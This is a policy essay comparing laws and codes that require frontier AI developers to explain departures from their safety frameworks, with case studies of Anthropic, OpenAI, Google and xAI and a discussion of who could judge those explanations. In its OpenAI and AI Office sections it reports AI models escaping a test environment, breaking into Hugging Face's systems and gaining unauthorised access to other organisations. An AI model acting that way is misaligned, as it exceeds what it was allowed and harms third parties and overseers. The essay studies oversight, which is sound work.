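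Developers have a reason to amend their frameworks before they break a commitment. A developer that drops a commitment and publishes the required justification faces no penalty, but one that breaks the commitment violates the law and can be fined, even if it openly explains why. Because a developer has 30 days to publish the justification, it could release a model under the weaker framework first. It would have to publish a transparency report by the time of release, summarizing its risk assessments and the other steps it took under the framework, so careful readers might notice the change before the justification appeared.

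Developers may withhold material from their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and justify removing it, as far as those concerns allow. This is a small comply-or-explain rule, with publication as the norm.

SB 53 does not require a developer to declare that it has departed from its framework, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance, much as the German courts penalise an inaccurate declaration. A developer that has departed from its framework is therefore safer saying nothing than lying about it or admitting it. The attorney general, who enforces the law, would have to learn of a breach from an incident, a comparison of documents or an employee. SB 53 protects staff in California from retaliation if they report evidence that their employer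 has violated it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a more detailed framework than California's SB 53 and gives developers 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report most critical safety incidents. METR considers the two laws otherwise quite similar, so the RAISE Act shares SB 53's main gap, which is that developers don't have to routinely explain departures from their frameworks.

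### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois's SB 315 addresses this gap. It covers the same companies and risks as SB 53, and from 1 January 2028 every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it meets the law's framework requirements, including whether it followed its own framework.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied. It must explain any material deviations and the reasons for them, recommend corrections and assess the developer's internal controls. According to METR, the developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted version and a summary of the findings on its website. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general must also get the redacted version.

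The Illinois law is the only AI law discussed here that will routinely make public the reasons for departures from a safety framework. The auditor writes the account, which should help with undeclared departures, the most serious failure in company reporting. Outsiders have few published facts they can use to check a developer's claims, but the auditor will be entitled to all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit.

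European auditors of governance statements only confirm that a company has given its reasons. The Illinois auditor also has to recommend corrections, so it can hardly avoid forming an opinion on the deviation, but it does not have to judge whether the model is safe. METR describes the audit as procedural, meaning that a developer that perfectly follows a weak framework will receive a good report.

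SB 315 has other limits. The auditor decides which deviations are material, and the developer controls the redactions. The developer also selects and pays the auditor, although the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and its payment cannot depend on its findings. A published deviation may help the attorney general prove a violation, and METR reports that the other state laws have fines similar to California's. Developers will therefore have a motive to argue with their auditors about what counts as a deviation, or to amend the framework before the audit.

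### The UK Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers illegal and harmful content on social networks, search engines and similar services. It has a neater rule on alternatives to a code than any of the AI laws. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes that recommend specific measures. The law treats a service that takes those measures as having met the related duty, which is stronger protection than signing the EU Code provides.

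A service may use alternatives to the recommended measures, but it must keep a written record listing the measures it has not taken, describing the alternatives, and explaining how they fulfil the duty and how it considered users' freedom of expression and privacy. For example, Ofcom recommends that certain services compare uploaded images with a database of known images of child sexual abuse. A service that relied on a different detection system would have to name the measure it had not adopted and explain how its own system met the duty.

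Parliament thus made something very like a gap analysis a legal requirement for each measure, while the EU guidelines only suggest one. But the service keeps the record in its own files, and Ofcom reads it only if it asks for it. Like the adherence assessment under the EU Code, the record may make a company think before departing from a measure, but it does not guarantee that anyone will check the reasoning. The possible fine is larger than in the EU, since Ofcom can fine a service that fails in its duties up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

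### The rules compared

| Rule | What the company explains | To whom | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, for developers outside the Code | How its own measures meet the Act's duties | AI Office, in confidence | The guidelines set no fixed date | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code, changelog | How and why it changed its framework | AI Office | Within five business days of confirming the update | AI Act fines if it has also broken the Act |
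| EU Code, adherence assessment | Each departure from its own framework, with reasons | Nobody unless the AI Office asks | At least every 12 months | As for the changelog |
| EU Code, Model Report | Why the risks are acceptable; alternative security methods; the lack of an outside evaluator | AI Office; the public may see a summary | By the model's release, with a short delay possible | As for the changelog |
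| SB 53, California | Material changes to its framework | The public | Within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | Broadly as in California, with a more detailed framework | The public | From 1 January 2027 | Similar to California |
| SB 315, Illinois | Material deviations and their reasons, as reported by an auditor | The public and state authorities, with redactions | Yearly from 2028, within 30 days of the audit report | Similar to California |
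| Online Safety Act, UK | Which code measures it has not taken, and how its alternatives meet the duty | Its own records; Ofcom on request | While it uses the alternatives | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |

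## How AI developers have explained departures from their own frameworks

The laws on frontier AI are too new to have produced many public explanations, and the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028. So far, most known explanations come from documents the developers chose to publish and from their replies to reporters and watchdogs. In five cases between 2024 and 2026, the only developer to say it had fallen short of its own framework was Anthropic, in the earliest case.

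If a framework would prevent a developer from proceeding with a model, the developer can depart from the framework and explain why, rewrite the commitment before it binds, or proceed and argue that the commitment never applied. The developer gives reasons in all three cases, so they look alike to outsiders, but a developer that rewrites or reinterprets a commitment never has to admit breaking it.

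A British company that departs from the corporate governance code has to explain why. It cannot reinterpret the code instead, because the FRC writes the code and decides what it means. British American Tobacco, for example, could not decide that the nine-year limit on its chair's tenure started when he became chair, which would have given him until 2030. An AI developer writes its own framework and is usually the only one with the authority to interpret it.

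### Anthropic's review of its first year

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. When it released the second version on 15 October 2024, it also reported on how well it had followed the first. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) gives a short account, and the company's policy page, which Anthropic (2026) still maintains, lists four shortfalls:

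- **Late tests.** The policy called for evaluations every three months, and the latest had finished three days late. Anthropic said its teams had used the time to get better performance out of the model, which made the results more reliable.
- **Different tests.** Anthropic had replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for measuring autonomy, without updating the policy. It believed the new tasks were a stronger test.
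- **Weak tests.** Some evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Without them, a model can seem less capable than it is.
- **A missing safety margin.** In one subject, the evaluations were not designed to establish the "6x scaling buffer" in the policy, a margin meant to allow for further growth in the model. Anthropic said its techniques could not predict this confidently, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

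Anthropic concluded that all four posed minimal risk. It does not date the late evaluations, so readers cannot tell how long it waited to report them.

This is the closest any developer has come to a comply-or-explain statement. The second item is especially candid because Anthropic counted the episode as a shortfall even though it said the old wording was ambiguous and only "could be interpreted" as requiring an update to the policy.

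The account also has weaknesses. Anthropic gives no reason for leaving out the basic techniques. The short announcement says the evaluations showed the models to be sufficiently far from the thresholds, but it does not mention the missing margin, which was a reason to be less sure of that conclusion.

Anthropic changed its practice for only one of the four shortfalls, by tracking gaps in its testing techniques. It addressed the other three by changing the policy instead. The new version removed the ambiguity about placeholder tasks, noted the problem with the margin, and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Longer intervals may well produce better tests, as Anthropic argued, but the extension also relaxed the requirement that Anthropic had missed.

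### OpenAI's reading of its own framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes the release of a model rated "High" conditional on safeguards. It also covers misalignment, the risk that a model acts deceptively or works against its developer's intentions. OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, and the outside commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* interpreted the new version as triggering the misalignment safeguards when a model is rated High for cybersecurity.

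On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. The framework could seem to require safeguards for any internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that it would clarify this in future versions.

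OpenAI also conceded in the card that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for the report on safeguards against these risks. The monitoring took place after the fact, so it could not prevent harm.

Within five days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore California's SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). A spokesperson said that indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, showed that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release. California's attorney general would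 neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the facts on the day of release, since its critics learned from the card that the safeguards were incomplete. But its explanation depends on the model having limited autonomy, which OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure. Other parts of the card suggest the model was more autonomous. They describe "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated attacks, and report that US government testers saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis.

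OpenAI also handled two similar uncertainties differently. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model was High. It could not reliably measure long-range autonomy, but there it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. The card doesn't explain why only the first case called for caution.

SB 53 may encourage developers to argue about the wording in this way, because an open explanation does not excuse a breach.

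### How the explanation held up

The February explanation named the condition that would trigger the safeguards, so critics could return to it when OpenAI's models changed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan (2026) reported that the models had apparently worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

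The incident also raised the question of whether the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. This level covers a model that can independently find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems, or carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. When Fortune asked whether the models had reached it, OpenAI did not answer, but said it was reviewing the incident and would publish a technical report.

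Johnston thought the models were Critical on a plain reading of the definition, but acknowledged that it was open to dispute. The definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. Outsiders could not settle the point because OpenAI had not said how it would apply the definition.

By August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It had also introduced new monitoring with a compute overhead of about 20%. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model the company had designated Critical, so OpenAI did not simply interpret the top threshold to avoid applying it. But when asked in July, it did not publicly explain why the models in the Hugging Face incident fell below that threshold, if it believed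 they did.

OpenAI came closest to disclosing a failure of its own on 20 July, when *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI therefore paused access and used what it had learned to build new evaluations. The disclosure is useful and concerns internal use, the subject of the February dispute, but OpenAI presents it as a lesson about testing and does not identify a commitment that it failed to keep. No developer seems to have volunteered a departure from its framework in 2026 as Anthropic did in 2024.

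### Google and xAI

The Midas Project, a watchdog, has also documented cases involving Google and xAI. The accounts below come from Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and give the watchdog's version of events, so the companies might dispute parts of them.

Google's framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

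When The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. In response to a follow-up question, Google said it had also carried out additional evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

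That inference is based on timing, and Google may have had an innocent explanation. If it ran the additional evaluations, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the update and failed only to publish the results. But Google gave its reasons only when asked, and its second answer made the first look incomplete, because it is unclear why Google needed more evaluations if the old ones applied.

xAI's case is simpler. According to Gallagher, its framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company's justification was that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

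Gallagher objects that a model acting on its own in software may pose a greater risk of escaping control than a chatbot does. The timing is an even stronger objection, because xAI had published the framework one week earlier and could have exempted coding models in it. xAI might have had a better defence elsewhere in the framework. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, quotes a clause under which a model's expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". xAI could have given a real explanation by admitting that it had exceeded the limit and arguing under that clause that the benefits justified it.

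### Anthropic's new policy

Anthropic made the largest change by rewriting its commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

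Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge. In the announcement, published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
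- One company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strongest standard of protection for model weights "currently not possible".

Anthropic also considered defining the safeguards at higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this because doing so would undermine the spirit of the policy. The FRC would approve of a company arguing against the alternatives in this way. But the announcement never uses the word "pause", so a reader who did not know the old policy could finish it without learning what Anthropic had given up. In April, version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit.

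Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". By its own account, at least one of those levels was close. Two weeks earlier, it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had mitigated the risks of misalignment. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

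Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the earlier policy had put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models did not have the abilities in question, though he did not think this had led the company to make unreasonable judgements. If he is right, a strict commitment can make a developer's reports on its own models less reliable. Openly rewriting the framework may then do less harm than repeatedly issuing doubtful findings that the models fall just short of the threshold.

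The objection to the rewrite is that a commitment protects nobody if the developer that made it can drop it as soon as it becomes burdensome. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that developers would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees calling the policy an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. Outsiders who relied on the old pledge had no say in replacing it.

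Smaller changes can go unnoticed. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. On its policy page, Anthropic calls this a minor revision and refers readers to a changelog for details. Later that month, Anthropic applied the standard for the first time when it activated the set of safeguards the standard belongs to.

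Version 3.0 also introduced something close to comply or explain. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it has promised regular Risk Reports that address any gaps between its current measures and those recommendations. The recommendations work like a code and the reports would explain departures from it, but Anthropic wrote the code and can revise it.

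Anthropic publishes what it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" safety goals and promises to grade its progress towards them. In April it reported that it had met two, one of which was to launch ambitious research projects on security. It will be a harder test of this system when the company misses a goal and has to explain why.

### A second document for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate document for their legal duties. According to Gallagher, Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. She describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI (2026) followed in May with a Frontier Governance Framework covering its duties under California's law and the EU Code. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach,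 including practices that go beyond the law.

A reasonable argument for having two documents is that a developer will promise less if it can be fined for breaking any promise, while a voluntary document lets it keep more ambitious commitments. But a duty to explain departures might then cover only the enforceable document, with its weaker commitments. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute concerned the Preparedness Framework. In a similar dispute, OpenAI might reply that the safeguards in question were voluntary, and California's attorney general would have to decide whether the law covered them.

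### How the explanations score

The table scores the five cases against the FRC's five criteria. The FRC has not assessed these explanations, and another reader might reasonably move several scores up or down a step.

| Explanation | Context | Rationale | Risks and mitigation | Timescale | Clear and persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 (admitted departure) | **Met.** Lists four shortfalls against specific requirements | **Partly.** No reason for leaving out basic test techniques | **Partly.** Calls the risk minimal but offers little evidence | **Met.** Three days for the delay; the new policy or new tracking deals with the rest | **Partly.** Specific, but readers cannot check the claims about risk |
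| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex (reinterpretation) | **Partly.** Identifies the wording but denies a departure | **Partly.** States the intended meaning without evidence that it was intended | **Partly.** Describes its monitoring and admits the limits | **Not met.** Promises clearer wording in "future versions" | **Not met.** Relies on an ability it cannot robustly measure |
| Google, Deep Think (reinterpretation) | **Not met.** Does not address the commitment | **Partly.** Says the earlier evaluations applied | **Partly.** Mentions further evaluations but gives no results | **Not met.** | **Not met.** Given only on request, and the answer changed |
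| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 (reinterpretation) | **Partly.** Says the model is for coding | **Partly.** Does not say why honesty matters less in coding | **Not met.** | **Not met.** | **Not met.** One sentence would cover any coding model |
| Anthropic, 2026 (rewrite) | **Partly.** Describes the circumstances but does not name the dropped pledge | **Met.** Gives three reasons and rejects an alternative | **Partly.** Promises Risk Reports but does not assess the risk of dropping the pledge | **Not met.** Does not say what would bring the pledge back | **Partly.** Frank about its failures, but readers must compare versions |

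The scores for Google and xAI depend on Gallagher's summary and could rise if the companies' own documents say more.

The developers' statements do worst on timescale because four of the five do not concede a departure that could end. A company that says the rule does not apply has no date to give. The criteria may be unfair to OpenAI for the same reason. If its reading of the framework is right, it complied and owed no explanation, so its note was voluntary. The FRC's criteria cannot settle whether that reading is right. They depend on agreement about what the provision means, which usually exists for a nine-year limit that the FRC itself interprets.

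An explanation's score also does not track how important the departure was. The best-scoring explanation, which covers a three-day delay among other things, was relatively easy to write, as was Rolls-Royce's explanation for a temporary gap in its committee rules. Anthropic's 2026 explanation has the strongest rationale in the table, and it accompanied the removal of the policy's most important promise.

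### Ratings of the frameworks

The most detailed rating of frameworks comes from the research organisation SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, it gives quotations, reasoning and suggested improvements, so readers can check each judgement.

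Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, as the breakdown shows:

| Subject | Best practice found among the twelve | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

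The scores are low partly because they compare AI developers with aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. The gap between the median and the best practice is more informative because it compares developers with what others in their own industry have already written down. That gap is largest for governance, where developers could borrow from other industries. Anthropic's score predates its 2026 framework rewrite.

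Many commitments are too vague for outsiders to determine whether a developer has kept them. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. A developer that considers a pause and decides against it has complied, so it has nothing to explain. All twelve frameworks also scored below 25% on defining how much risk the developer would tolerate. Some revisions weakened commitments without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues note that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat.

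These ratings can therefore show which developers have made commitments precise enough to break, but not which developers keep them. The researchers say that documented commitments may not reflect practice, that they assessed whether a commitment was present and not how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement. Developers that make more precise commitments may even be more likely to depart from them. Anthropic had to report a three-day delay because its first policy set an exact interval, whereas a developer with a vaguer framework could have been three months late without departing from it.

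In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the frameworks of five developers with the EU Code's measures on governance and transparency, without scoring them. It found no published framework from three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The comparison is useful for finding omissions. For example, the institute found no mention of internal or external audit in the frameworks of Meta and xAI. It also noted that xAI said it intended to publish information about its adherence to its framework. That would have been the natural place to explain the release of Grok Code Fast 1.

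### Checks on adherence

Nobody seems to have published comparable scores for how well developers follow their frameworks. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) argue in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that this is difficult because the people who carry out a framework know far more about it than anyone else, including the company's own board and many of its employees. The paper proposes that independent reviewers with access to internal information check whether a company follows its framework. As with the Illinois audits, a company could pass the check with a weak framework, even one that scores 8%. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to such reviews by 2025.

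Watchtower, the Midas Project's online tracker of safety policy changes and alleged violations, is currently the nearest thing to a public record of adherence. Most of the cases above come from it. It lists incidents rather than rating developers, so it does not show how often they kept their commitments, and it misses departures that leave no public trace, such as a test that a developer silently skipped. The Midas Project also campaigns for stronger rules, so it has a reason to read ambiguous cases against the companies, just as the companies have a reason to read them in their own favour.

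Outsiders may soon see more of OpenAI's safety work. OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover on-site access, discussions with employees, disputes and publication. Assessors with that access could have tested OpenAI's claim in February that its model lacked long-range autonomy. The Midas Project disputed that claim but had only published documents to work from.

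## Who would judge an AI developer's explanation

Company codes leave shareholders to judge a company's reasons because shareholders bear most of the loss if its board fails. Morrison's investors tolerated its poor explanations for years and lost money when the profit warnings came. Most of the people a dangerous AI model could harm own no shares in its developer. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients would have had no vote on the developer's directors and no say in whether its reason for skipping a safety test was good enough.

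A reliable judge would need a stake in the outcome, access to the evidence, the competence to understand it and the power to act, and no candidate clearly has all four.

| Possible judge | Stake | Access | Competence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Can lose what they invested, but no more | Good for the largest, published documents for the rest | Mostly financial | Vote, sell or refuse new money |
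| EU AI Office | Acts for the people at risk, under political pressure | Can demand documents and access to models | Growing, with about 40 safety staff | Fines, orders and recalls |
| US state agencies | Act for the people at risk | Incident reports and published documents; Illinois audits from 2028 | Untested | Fines |
| Independent auditors | Their fees and reputation | Potentially the widest | Few combine AI and audit expertise | Almost none of their own |
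| Business customers | Losses when a model fails them | Documentation for building on the model | Varies | Change supplier or complain |
| Insurers | Claims, if the developer is liable | Whatever the developer discloses to get cover | Probably limited on new risks | Raise the price or refuse cover |
| Researchers, journalists and the public | Bear much of the harm | Published documents and leaks | High in a few organisations | Publicity |

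### Investors

Even careful, well-informed investors could accept an explanation that everyone else should reject, because they cannot lose more than they invested. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer skips a recommended test to release a model two months early. The early release is worth $2 billion to its investors, but skipping the test adds a 1% chance of an accident that costs other people $500 billion. The expected harm is $5 billion, far more than the gain. If the developer is worth $100 billion and the accident wipes it out, however, the investors' expected loss is only $1 billion, so they come out ahead. The same conflict can arise whenever an accident could cost far more than the developer is worth.

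A pension fund with shares in most large companies would lose money if an AI-run cyberattack damaged many of them at once, so it has a reason to want stricter safeguards than a venture capitalist would. However, funds that invest this widely rarely have the staff to study one company's explanations.

Stock market listings would bring in more shareholders without closing the gap. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an argument by Kristo Lehtonen of the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, who notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to list. He thinks the high stakes encourage risk-taking.

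### The AI Office's powers and first requests

The AI Office can do much more than investors. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers designed to escalate. First, the office can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if its Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and request access to it, including the source code. Finally, it can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. The panel has 60 independent experts (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

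A developer can also offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding. This would suit a developer that says it will comply later, because the Commission could make its date an obligation. The FRC cannot hold a British company to the date in its explanation.

The AI Office prefers to start with private talks, called technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) calls them "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where they are not enough. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, describes the supervision before August 2026 as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

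The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its investigatory powers took effect, according to Mätzler, although Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data. The safety questions covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market.

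OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, after the Hugging Face incident and another in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) says both companies had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which the office judged insufficient. The article cites a Euronews report that Constantin's outlet had not verified. If the report is right, this is the closest a regulator has come to rejecting a frontier developer's account of its safety practices.

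Whether the AI Act covers such incidents is disputed because they happened during testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say the rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission can enforce them from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. The New Indian Express reports both positions in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. If the lawmakers are right, the office may be unable to demand reasons for some of the most important departures. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance, concerned safeguards on internal use.

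### The AI Office's staff and independence

The unit that exercises these powers had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and The New Indian Express later gave a total of around 125. With 36 to 40 staff and about ten companies under questioning on safety, there are roughly four people per company. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

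Outside experts can help, but the Scientific Panel is not a permanent inspection body. It held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, and its second regular meeting on 23 November. The office is trying to rely less on what developers tell it. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models.

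A regulator still needs access to the models. The New Indian Express reported that the EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export control orders, and that an anonymous EU official admitted this could happen again. The official also said the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. A regulator in that position may, for reasons unrelated to safety, accept a weak explanation.

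So far there have been only requests, with no announced fine or order, which is not unusual for the first few months. Christoph points out that the Commission began formal proceedings against X within months of gaining powers over large online platforms, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

American state agencies have less information. California's attorney general receives no regular account of departures from a developer's framework, and agencies in Illinois will not start receiving audit reports until 2028.

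### Independent auditors

Homewood and colleagues propose third-party compliance reviews, which check whether a developer follows its own framework. They distinguish these from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation reduce the risks enough. A compliance review can therefore establish that a developer departed from its framework, but someone else may have to decide whether the reason was good.

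The reviewer can start with published policies and organisation charts, go on to internal reports and staff interviews, and finally examine codebases and monitoring systems. It then needs to test vague promises. It can translate the framework into a list of controls. If the framework promises a biology test before each release, for example, the reviewer could look for a dated result for every model released that year. It can also judge how mature each process is.

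Competent reviewers are hard to find. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms high on compliance work but low on AI expertise. They give the opposite ratings to organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research. They suggest pairing the two kinds, although this raises costs and can make it unclear who is responsible for the result. The AI Office has published a workshop report on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators of models need. Virkkunen said the Commission sent companies guidance on external evaluation along with its requests.

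Access creates security risks. A reviewer may see how the developer protects its model weights, and a leak of those details could help someone steal the weights. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case they describe, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach the bank Capital One's data. Developers can reduce the risk by vetting reviewers, logging the files they open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. These precautions, along with interviews and legal checks, take time, and some of the cost is fixed regardless of the review's size, so smaller developers may not be able to afford a review.

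Reviewers can also be wrong. A reviewing firm that wants to keep a large client may be too lenient, especially if it sells that client other services, though it also benefits from a reputation for honesty. Employees may hold back because they fear retaliation or would profit from a release. Lawyers also have reason to be cautious, because a review showing that the company knew of a danger and did nothing could later help prove negligence. But staff sometimes tell an outsider about problems they have not reported to senior management.

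A reviewer's power depends mostly on what the developer has agreed to do with the findings. In the most modest version that Homewood and colleagues outline, the developer announces only that a review took place and does not delay anything. In the most comprehensive one, it publishes a summary, gives key outsiders the details in private and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. Under the modest version, the public would learn almost nothing about whether an explanation was true.

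### Business customers and insurers

A bank that runs its customer service on a developer's model has a direct interest in the developer's safeguards, especially against data theft. It can switch suppliers, and the AI Office has opened a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models to report suspected breaches of the law. But customers are mainly harmed when a model fails them, so the bank has little commercial reason to ask whether a model that works well for it could also give someone else meaningful help with a biological weapon.

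Insurers could be better judges in principle, because an insurer that covers harm to third parties has to pay for damage that investors can ignore. It could demand evidence before offering cover and charge more if the explanation is weak. This only works if a court would hold the developer liable. The EU has shelved planned AI liability rules that, The New Indian Express reports, would have made it easier to hold developers accountable for harm. Insurers also set prices from records of past losses, and there are hardly any for the catastrophes that frontier safety frameworks address. An insurer would probably exclude a risk that could bankrupt it, and it would then have no reason to read the explanation.

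### The case for relying on publicity

The FRC defends the use of publicity in company law. None of the writers discussed here proposes relying on publicity alone for frontier AI, but there is a good case for it.

Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the law can follow frontier development relatively easily because so few firms do it. The small number of firms also makes it easier for others to read their frameworks. Proxy advisers have to cover thousands of companies, whereas METR compared twelve frameworks, which one researcher could read in a week or two. Specialists already read the frameworks closely, as the Midas Project did before it challenged OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex.

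Developers also have reputations to protect with customers, recruits and governments. Homewood and colleagues expect a company that volunteers for compliance reviews to build a stronger reputation over time. They add that publishing the results could reduce the pressure to release untested models, because each developer would have evidence that its rivals were keeping their safeguards in place.

Flexibility is perhaps the best argument for requiring developers only to publish their reasons, because good practice is still changing. Ball gives the example of legal thresholds for AI models, many of which predate "reasoning" models. These models gain much of their ability from additional training after the main training run, so those thresholds would have missed them even though they were plainly at the frontier. A regulator that rejected unfamiliar methods could make the same mistake with safeguards,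 while a developer that only has to publish its reasons can try something better.

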